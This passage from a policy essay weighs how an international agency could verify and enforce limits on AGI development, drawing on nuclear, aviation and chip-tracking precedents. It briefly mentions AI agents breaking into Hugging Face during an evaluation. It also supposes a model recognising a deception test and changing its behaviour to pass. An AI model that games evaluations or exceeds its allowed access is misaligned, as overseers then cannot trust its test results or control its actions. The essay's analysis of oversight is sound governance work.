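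Iran suspended cooperation later that month, complaining that the IAEA had not condemned the attacks (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026). It has since let inspectors into some undamaged sites but none of the bombed ones. In the quarter before the Board's November 2026 meeting, inspectors inspected only the Bushehr power plant (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Nobody outside Iran can say what happened to its 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade.

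Iran says the strikes made safe access impossible. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that no technical obstacle remains and that inspectors have long been ready to return. Even if the four governments are right, the bombing gave Iran a reason to keep inspectors out. A government that expected an attack on its data centres would have a similar reason to hide them.

A gap in inspections could do even more damage with AGI. If inspectors return to Iran, they may still be able to find and weigh the uranium, but if Canada shut inspectors out of a data centre for two months, a company could finish training Heron, copy it to another country and delete the original.

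### Why states listen to ICAO

ICAO's Council adopts safety standards by a two-thirds vote. A state that cannot or will not meet a standard must file a difference, which tells ICAO how the state's own rules depart from it. ICAO then informs the other members. Filing is legal, but other states have to recognise the state's aircraft certificates and pilot licences only if the rules behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's.

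The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) began compulsory safety audits in 1999. Its auditors examine the national regulator, not each airline. They ask whether the regulator has adequate laws and enough qualified staff, checks airlines before licensing them, and fixes the problems it finds. ICAO publishes its most serious concerns but cannot ground an aircraft.

When ICAO finds safety failings, other states impose the penalties. In 2015 ICAO auditors found that Thailand's regulator had not properly checked the airlines it certified. Japan and South Korea barred Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which blocked new services there. Thailand created a new regulator and rechecked its airlines. ICAO lifted its warning in 2017, but the United States did not restore the rating until 2025.

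The penalty can even work against a powerful state. On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, the second of that model to crash in five months. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and the European Union on 12 March, while the American regulator still considered it safe. The United States followed on 13 March. Foreign regulators acted because they did not want the aircraft over their own cities, not to punish the United States or enforce an ICAO decision.

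An AGI certifier could copy most of this system, but it should limit the right to file differences. Canada could reasonably depart from a standard on how long Heron's developer keeps its records, but it should not be able to opt out of requiring an off-switch. Aviation rules are also easier to enforce because an airliner must land somewhere, and the country with the runway can refuse it. There may be no equivalent checkpoint for Heron, which could reach customers over the internet or work only inside the company that built it.

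### What inspectors could count

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) proposes checking that nobody is using AI chips for large training runs. Ideally, an agreement would ban dangerous AI directly, but Scher and Thiergart consider this intractable for now because people understand the dangers too poorly. Chips are convenient to count because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits, and three companies make the special memory that AI chips need.

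Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break verification into four questions: whether a developer trained and ran its models as it claimed, whether the models have the properties that the rules require, whether the developer has accounted for all the computing in its known data centres, and whether it has any hidden data centres. They outline six largely independent approaches and think that any one of them, fully implemented, could answer all four questions. But the hardware-based approaches still need substantial research, and nobody knows how well whistleblower programmes, interviews or intelligence work would perform. The table lists individual methods, most of which answer only some of the questions.

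| Method | What it can detect | Maturity | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large data centres | In use | Small or disguised sites, and what any chip is doing |
| Power records | Large, constant electricity use | Ready for rough checks | Whether the load is AI |
| Chip registry | Where new chips go | Near-term | Chips sold earlier or stolen on the way |
| Signal-delay checks | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term in software | What the chip is doing |
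| Site visits | Numbers of chips and how they are connected | Ready | Undeclared sites and activity between visits |
| Network taps | Work that does not match declarations | Needs research | Undeclared sites |
| Meters on chips and proofs of training | Amount of computing and how a model was trained | Needs research | Older chips without these features |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden sites and false declarations | Ready | Secrets kept by small, loyal teams |

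The maturity ratings mostly follow *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which assesses 20 methods. Ansari found that the methods most needed to verify a treaty were the least mature. Meters built into chips could take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. In tests with cooperative data centres, software can already recognise AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to fool it.

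One promising method would check a whole data centre at its connection to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that records a timestamp and a short code, or hash, for all data passing in or out. The operator must later show that the work it declared would have produced exactly that traffic. The paper does not cover undeclared data centres, where nobody would have installed the device.

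*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes continuous on-site verification of chips in declared centres. Inspectors could also limit how fast the chips exchange data, so that the chips could still run existing models but large training runs would be difficult. These controls are much stricter than the quarterly and yearly visits that Christoph proposes for IAIGO.

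### How small a data centre could be

Hidden data centres are the hardest problem. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare data centres by how many Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, they hold. A data centre with 10,000 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs unusually large cooling equipment for its size. In one test, software found every data centre above that size in satellite images and missed every smaller one. A data centre with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

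The table shows how long each size of facility would need for three amounts of training, if its chips ran at 40% of a theoretical 10¹⁵ operations a second.

| Chips | How visible it is | MAGIC's limit (10²⁴ FLOP) | GPT-4 (2.1 × 10²⁵) | Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fits in a container | 10 months | 17 years | 400 years |
| 1,000 | Resembles an ordinary commercial building | 1 month | 20 months | 40 years |
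| 10,000 | Usually visible, unless disguised | 3 days | 2 months | 4 years |
| 100,000 | Difficult to hide | 7 hours | 6 days | 5 months |

An agency could therefore enforce a high limit much more easily than a low one. A developer with 1,000 hidden chips could break MAGIC's limit in a month, but would need 40 years to match the computation used to train Grok 4. With 10,000 chips, it could train a model on the scale of GPT-4 between two of IAIGO's quarterly inspections.

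Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million. Not all of these would be in secret data centres, let alone the same one, but there could still be enough for some very large violations. If the agency tracked every new chip from the factory, it would mainly have to search for hidden chips once, when the treaty began.

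### What the chip count would miss

As developers learned to do more with each chip, an agency would have to keep lowering its limit, and each time it would have to cover smaller, less visible data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten expect efforts to find hidden capacity to fail before efforts to track new chips or monitor known sites.

Developers could also spread training across many small sites. According to Ansari, startups have already used chips on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections, to train models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). This is still far from the frontier, since GPT-3 had 175 billion, but the methods are improving.

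Other loopholes don't require hidden chips. A company could improve an existing model with a small amount of extra training, or use a large model to teach a small one. It could also give a finished model more computing time for each answer, which improves performance without a new training run. An agency that counted only the original training would miss all three methods.

The most serious gap in inspection may be a company's internal use of its own models. If a treaty lets companies run existing models, Heron's developer could run Heron on declared chips and have it design a more capable successor. An inspector checking for large training runs might not be able to distinguish this from serving customers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation, so an accurate record of OpenAI's chips and training runs would not have revealed the attack. The agency would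 also need reports from inside the company about what its models were doing.

### Keeping the rules and being safe

Baker and colleagues distinguish between checking whether a developer followed a rule and judging whether the rule achieves its purpose. With nuclear material, compliance is fairly good evidence that a rule is achieving its purpose, because a state without enough uranium or plutonium cannot build a bomb. There is no known amount of computing below which an AI system cannot be dangerous.

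Inspectors might confirm, for example, that Heron's developer stayed below the training limit and that Heron passed the required test for deception. But Heron could have recognised the test and changed its behaviour to pass, so the agency could certify that the developer had followed the rules, but not that Heron was safe.

The agency should therefore report the two findings separately and use different staff for them. Inspectors and computer security specialists can count chips and check records, but judging Heron's behaviour needs researchers who can say how confident they are and publish their disagreements. Penalties could be automatic when a limit is broken, since other governments could check the evidence, but they should not be automatic when the finding is a disputed opinion about safety. A regulator could still reasonably delay Heron's release because of such an opinion.

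### Whether AGI is enough like nuclear technology

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss the IAEA as a model, but most of those also stress its limits. Critics make five main points:

- AI is a general-purpose technology, while a nuclear weapon has one use.
- Anyone can copy software, and it is harder to detect than uranium.
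- Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments built the first bombs.
- AI changes faster than international institutions can respond.
- Governments disagree about the danger, and had no AI equivalent of Hiroshima to unite them.

Critics add that the IAEA has often struggled to enforce its own rules. One reply is that inspectors do not have to monitor software. Hatz cites a 2023 study by Mauricio Baker, which found that states could make AI verification about as manageable as nuclear verification if they focused on chips and prepared the methods in advance. This answers part of the objection about software, but only until someone copies a finished model, since a thief who stole Heron would not need the chips that trained it.

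Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even where the two technologies differ. Nuclear history gives researchers a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, provides cautionary examples of failed plans, and makes ambitious proposals seem less absurd. This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it does not show that an "IAEA for AI" would work. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of case studies with the company's own conclusions, similarly recommends asking which functions AI needs instead of which institution to copy.

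The nuclear analogy can also be dangerous. One proposal that Hatz reviews, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", adapts mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would attack because both would be destroyed. Rival powers would threaten to attack AI infrastructure to deter each other from seeking dominance through superintelligence. Iran's response to the bombing suggests that such threats would make it harder to get honest declarations.

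Another difference, which critics could emphasize more, is that an AGI agency would have to inspect the countries leading in AI first. The non-proliferation treaty let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons, and the IAEA applies full safeguards only to states without such weapons. An AGI agency would be asking the United States and China to accept checks that the nuclear powers mostly imposed on others.

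### The Security Council's veto

The Security Council can order sanctions or military action. A decision needs nine of 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto it. Under the UN Charter, a state involved in a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement but not when it votes on enforcement, so the United States could veto sanctions against itself.

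The two referrals of Iran show that enforcement depends heavily on the permanent members of the UN Security Council. After the IAEA's Board reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered it to halt some nuclear work and imposed several rounds of sanctions when it refused. On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran again, by 23 votes to three. Two permanent members, Russia and China, voted against, and the Arms Control Association therefore judged the Council unlikely to act in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

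Eight days later, Russia and China vetoed a resolution that would have kept UN experts monitoring the existing sanctions on Iran (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). Eleven of the Security Council's 15 members had voted for it. Russia had already used its veto to end similar monitoring of North Korea in March 2024. In October, Grossi was still asking the Council to help him get into Iran's sites (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

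The sanctions survived because of a clause in the 2015 nuclear deal. Britain, France and Germany could complain that Iran was breaking the deal, and the old sanctions would return unless the UN Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A veto could block that vote, but it could not stop the sanctions from returning. The three countries used this "snapback" clause in 2025.

An AGI treaty could copy the snapback from the Iran deal, so that penalties began automatically after a serious violation unless the Security Council stopped them. This might work against a country without a veto, such as Canada. But the United States and China would have to agree in advance to automatic penalties against themselves, which the permanent members did not do in the Iran deal. Christoph's plan to refer uncooperative states to the Council therefore fails for the United States and China, where it matters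 most.

### Refusing to trade

Trade exclusion does not require a Security Council vote. Each government can decide for itself which AI systems to admit and where to allow chip exports, just as ICAO's members decide which airlines may land. Trager and colleagues designed their certifier around this idea. "Chips for Peace", a proposal described by Hatz, would combine national regulation, shared benefits, and restrictions on supplies to countries that do not join.

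The United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Ansari cites an assessment that these controls have been "mostly successful", although smugglers and traders have evaded them through other countries. Using such restrictions as a penalty would hurt small states most.

The threat is weaker against China because the United States has already carried out much of it. Offering China an incentive might work better. Baker and colleagues suggest that if outsiders could verify how customers used exported chips, governments could replace some country-wide bans with narrower rules. China would then be able to buy more chips if it accepted inspections, which would also increase American companies' sales.

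Other countries have more power over the United States than they might seem to. American developers depend on Taiwanese chip factories and Dutch chipmaking machines. But Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence, and the Netherlands is a NATO ally, so neither is likely to cut off supplies over a disputed violation. Foreign regulators would be more willing to block a single dangerous AI system, as they did when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, because they would be protecting their own people. Such a block could stop an American company from selling the system abroad, but not from using it in the United States.

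Some engineers propose enforcing exclusion through the chips themselves. One design would require a regularly renewed licence for each chip and cut the chip to 1% of its normal performance when the licence expired. Several governments could share control, so that no single country could switch off another's chips. The hardware still needs research, and states may refuse to buy chips that foreigners can disable.

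If neither the Council nor trade can force the United States and China to comply, they may have to hold each other to an agreement. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their medium-range ground-launched missiles, and each sent inspectors to the other's sites. They eliminated 2,692 missiles by 1991. No higher authority could have punished either country for cheating, but each knew that the other could leave the treaty and rebuild. An AGI agency could support a similar bargain by giving both governments evidence of compliance that they trusted. The threat of the other side leaving would be a weaker deterrent than it was with missiles, though, because a country that secretly built AGI first might no longer fear that the other would build it too.

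## Whether states would found it, join it and do so in time

States could found the agency in four main ways. In the precedents below, the process took from about two years to almost nineteen.

### Four routes to an agency

States usually found a UN agency by making a new treaty and then an agreement with the UN. Governments agree on the treaty's text, ratify it under their own laws, and wait until enough others have done the same. The General Assembly then approves the agreement with the UN, in a vote that no country can veto. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA to the Assembly in December 1953, and its statute took effect in July 1957. The International Maritime Organization took much longer. States adopted its treaty in March 1948, but several shipping nations feared that the organization would interfere in their commercial business. The treaty required 21 members, including seven with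 large merchant fleets, and did not have them until March 1958.

The General Assembly could also create an AGI programme by resolution and let states turn it into an agency later. It founded the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) this way in November 1966. States adopted a constitution for UNIDO in 1979, which took effect in June 1985. UNIDO could work until then, but only with the limited powers that the Assembly can give. The United States left UNIDO in 1996.

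A framework convention starts with general duties and adds stricter ones in protocols. States adopted a convention on the ozone layer in March 1985, and the Montreal Protocol, which limited specific chemicals, took effect in January 1989. The protocol lets its members tighten existing limits by vote, without new ratifications. An AGI treaty would need a similar procedure for any limit on training compute.

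A few willing states can start an organisation and let others join later. Germany, Denmark and Spain led the creation of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), which is not part of the UN. A preparatory conference met in April 2008, and the statute took effect in July 2010. The founders did not have to wait for the United States, which joined in 2011, or China, which joined a few years later.

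| Route | Precedent | Time taken | Same pace from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition that widens | IRENA, 2008 to 2010 | 2 years 3 months | Early 2029 |
| New treaty | IAEA, 1953 to 1957 | 3 years 8 months | Mid-2030 |
| Framework convention and protocol | Ozone layer, 1985 to 1989 | 3 years 9 months | Late 2030 |
| New treaty | International Maritime Organization, 1948 to 1958 | 10 years | Late 2036 |
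| Assembly body, later an agency | UNIDO, 1966 to 1985 | 18 years 7 months | Mid-2045 |
| Christoph's plan for IAIGO | None | 5 to 7 years | Late 2031 to late 2033 |

The comparison is rough because the IAEA's period starts with a speech and the International Maritime Organization's starts with a finished treaty. An agency is also not necessarily effective once it opens. The IAEA did not adopt its first inspection rules until 1961.

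The route seems to matter less than whether the leading states want the agency. The United States proposed the IAEA and offered it nuclear material, and the Soviet Union eventually joined the talks. The founders required 18 ratifications for the IAEA to start, including three from a list of five countries that contained both superpowers, so neither superpower could block it alone. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests requires ratification by all 44 countries on a list. Thirty years later it is still not in force, because several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

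### Two forecasts, two decades apart

In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, predicted that advanced AI would arrive much sooner than it had previously forecast. All the forecasters who wrote it think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless development is deliberately and substantially slowed. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

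The Forecasting Research Institute reported much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It asked experts and superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests, when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

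Different definitions explain only part of the gap between the forecasts. Replacing AI researchers is a narrower achievement than outperforming professionals in every office job, so it could come earlier. But beating top experts at virtually all tasks is at least as hard as the institute's milestone, and the AI Futures Project still thinks AI might do this before 2028. The institute polled its panel in April and May, before the Hugging Face breach became public, and some members might give earlier dates now.

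If the AI Futures Project is right, none of the four routes is fast enough, because even a coalition that matched IRENA's pace would not open its agency until early 2029. If the institute's panel is right, an agency that took as long as the International Maritime Organization would open with a decade to spare, and even one that took as long as UNIDO would open about two years before the median superforecaster's date.

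Governments cannot know which forecast to believe, but opening the agency too late could be worse than opening it too early. Opening 20 years early would waste some money and probably produce some rules that later had to be replaced, while opening a year late could leave the agency with nothing to control. That is a good reason to start now, but not to rely on a treaty alone.

States can also begin work before a treaty takes effect. They signed the civil aviation convention in December 1944, and a provisional organisation opened in June 1945, almost two years before ICAO replaced it. A provisional AGI agency could likewise collect incident reports and develop tests. It could hardly limit what Heron's developer could train, since few parliaments would let a government accept such a duty before they had voted on it.

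### The American position

The US government has opposed even much weaker arrangements. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Panel cannot recommend policy, so a government that voted against it is unlikely to accept foreign inspectors.

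President Trump went further in September 2026. He had dismissed the existential threat from AI as a "hoax", Roytburg reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026). On 22 September he told the General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The United States would watch AI through its own Department of Justice instead. American technology executives also agreed that month to follow a voluntary safety code of conduct.

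Four days after the speech, however, the United States and China announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued its working groups, which might stop disputes from escalating. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, the US Treasury secretary said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

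This is a real change, but not towards the UN. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump again opposed global regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Just before the meeting, his government had tightened restrictions on AI chip exports to China. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed these among the main threats to a fragile détente.

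Trump therefore seems to object to a global authority, but not to every agreement about AI. A channel between two governments could be useful sooner than an agency could. But if Heron escaped from Canada, neither Canada nor Malawi would be part of that channel.

American law offers an easier way to join than the usual approval of a treaty by two-thirds of the Senate. The United States joined the WHO through a joint resolution, which needs only a simple majority in each house and the president's signature. Trump's term ends in January 2029, around when an agency founded at IRENA's pace would open, so the founders could reasonably write the treaty with the next president in mind.

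### What China supports

China has been much friendlier to the UN. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 supported talks within the UN framework on an international institution to govern AI. Guterres praised the initiative in a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, which the UN published as *Technology that will shape the future of humanity* (2026). At the White House in September, Xi Jinping urged that AI stay "under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

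But this does not show that China would accept a strong agency. Before the General Assembly met, leaders of more than 20 countries, most of them European, called for binding safety measures on advanced AI. Roytburg reported that neither China nor the United States supported the call. China may want a UN body that gives every country a vote but does not inspect Chinese laboratories. China also risks little by supporting an agency as long as it can rely on the United States to oppose it. A better test would be whether China offered to admit inspectors if the United States did the same.

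### Guterres's deadline

The UN paid more attention to AI in the autumn of 2026 than ever before. On 21 September, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. Two days later, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council at a session France organised. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). A facilitator could help with all three.

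Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, for which Christoph wrote his plan. Aguirre wanted far more than Christoph proposed, including licences before development and a halt to recursive self-improvement. But he asked every country to impose these rules itself, immediately, and did not mention an international agency. He expects AGI within a year or two, so he probably thought an agency would take too long.

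On 23 November Guterres set a deadline. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados, he asked states to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight", in the words quoted by Dominican Republic Post's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026). The UN's own news service reported a more modest request, that states "begin discussions" on a framework. Its article, republished as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), lists what the framework should include:

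- shared safety measures, safeguards and standards
- common approaches to testing
- basic transparency requirements
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- support for countries that need help to apply all this

The list does not include a new agency. "Independent oversight" could mean a certifier, or only a few respected reviewers with no power over anyone. The next day Guterres told the Security Council that AI makers must be as accountable as those in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Each of those fields has an international agency, so he may have had one in mind for AI.

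States' response to an earlier deadline he proposed is not encouraging. In 2023 he asked them to conclude a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons by 2026, but in the same speech to the Security Council in November 2026, he was still asking them to start negotiating it.

The existing UN bodies are unlikely to gain powers within his year either. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Tony Oweke, a former Kenyan diplomat who helped create the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, expects no chance to review them until 2027 or 2028. Oweke called winning American support for a larger UN role "an extremely uphill task", but pointed out that any member state can introduce a resolution in the General Assembly at any time. A resolution ordering the feasibility study that the Council of Presidents' experts wanted would be a realistic use of the year.

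### A new leader and an empty treasury

Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the framework. States had not chosen a successor when he spoke in Barbados. The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the recommendation of the Security Council, where each permanent member has a veto. China blocked Kurt Waldheim's third term in 1981, and the United States blocked Boutros Boutros-Ghali's second in 1996. A candidate who wanted an AGI agency would therefore have had good reason not to campaign on it.

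Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, entered the race for UN Secretary-General in November 2025 with Argentina's nomination. He would bring rare experience of inspections and of governments that refuse them. But a Secretary-General cannot found an agency, only propose one, bring governments together and keep the subject on their agenda.

The UN is also short of money. Its members owed a record $1.57 billion in regular dues at the end of 2025, and in January 2026 Guterres warned them of "imminent financial collapse". The Assembly had approved a regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026, down from $3.72 billion. UN rules require it to credit members with unspent money, including money it never received.

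This is a strong argument against the UNIDO route, because an AGI programme inside the UN would compete for funds with offices that are already cutting staff. It's weaker against a specialised agency, which would collect its own dues, though many of the same governments would have to pay them. Guterres had also proposed closing or merging several UN bodies, which makes it awkward to ask for a new one.

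### If the United States or China stayed out

The agency would need the United States as a member to inspect most of the leading laboratories, and China as a member to reassure the US government that it was safe to slow down. If either stayed out, the agency might still be worth founding, depending on its purpose.

An agency that acted as a facilitator could train Malawi's regulators and compare incident reports without the United States or China. The body that monitors nuclear tests is an encouraging precedent. Although its treaty never took effect, its provisional staff run a network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. The United States and China host some of the stations, though neither has ratified the treaty. They might cooperate with an AGI agency in a similarly limited way.

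A **certifier** could work if its members had large enough markets. At the Barbados summit, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, said in a video message that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security to enter markets. Eighteen heads of state and government had signed the call. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted the power to cut off a foreign model in an emergency to be "a condition of the sale". Barbados could not impose that condition alone, but the EU, India and Japan might be able to if they acted together.

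One problem with this plan is that an American developer would have no certified regulator at home. The treaty could let the developer apply to a regulator in a member state instead. Drug makers already accept inspections by foreign countries where they want to sell. An American company might likewise submit its model to Canada's regulator, even if the United States stayed out of the agency.

States that refuse to join a UN agency for AGI could bypass it, as the United States may bypass the International Seabed Authority. The United States never joined the Authority, but this caused little trouble while nobody was ready to mine the deep seabed. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American licences for mining in international waters, and within days a company with ties to the Authority's contractors applied for one. The profits in AI are already enormous, so an international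 certifier would face competition from national licensing from the start.

A central authority would not be worth founding without both the United States and China. A training limit that bound only the other members would mostly restrain developers who were already behind. China would not join without the United States, because that would mean promising to stop while its main rival continued.

### Who should lead

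The likely members of Chesterman and Hall's coalition are spread across Europe, Asia and the Gulf, which would make the coalition harder to dismiss as a Western club. But they share no law on AI, have no obvious leader and host few of the leading laboratories.

Judit Bayer, a legal scholar, has proposed an organisation led by the EU. The EU could supply much of what the coalition lacks. It already has binding rules for general-purpose AI and officials who enforce them, and it can fine companies that want to sell to its 450 million people. It also includes the Netherlands, where ASML makes its chipmaking machines. The main risk is that other countries would see the organisation as a way to export European law. The September declaration came mostly from Europe, and India and Brazil would not like adopting rules they had no part in writing. The EU would do better to provide the money and the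 first inspectors, and to share voting power with other members.

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, prefers a US-led international project to develop AGI over a UN-led one. Its researchers William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar have suggested as a model Intelsat, a satellite organisation that the United States and ten other countries founded in 1964 under interim agreements. The American member began with about 61% of the votes, but permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped any member's share at 40%.

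The attraction of a US-led project is speed. The US government can give orders to American laboratories, and it is more likely to join something it controls. If the AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast is right, such a project may be the only international arrangement that could govern the most advanced systems in time.

Intelsat is a worrying model in one respect, because the Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971. Two satellite networks could coexist harmlessly, but two AGI projects would race each other. Intelsat's other members also had some influence because the United States needed them to build ground stations. For AGI, it needs foreign chip factories, but most members of a US-led project would have little to bargain with. An American president who considers the danger a hoax would also be a poor judge of when the project should stop.

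The coalition is the better starting point for an agency meant to last, with the EU's market and staff behind it. Its treaty could take effect after perhaps 20 countries ratified it, with no particular country required, and apply provisionally until then. A separate protocol could limit the most dangerous AI training and enter into force only when both the United States and China had ratified it, so neither would have to stop first. Until then, the agency could recruit the inspectors and develop the tests that the protocol would need.
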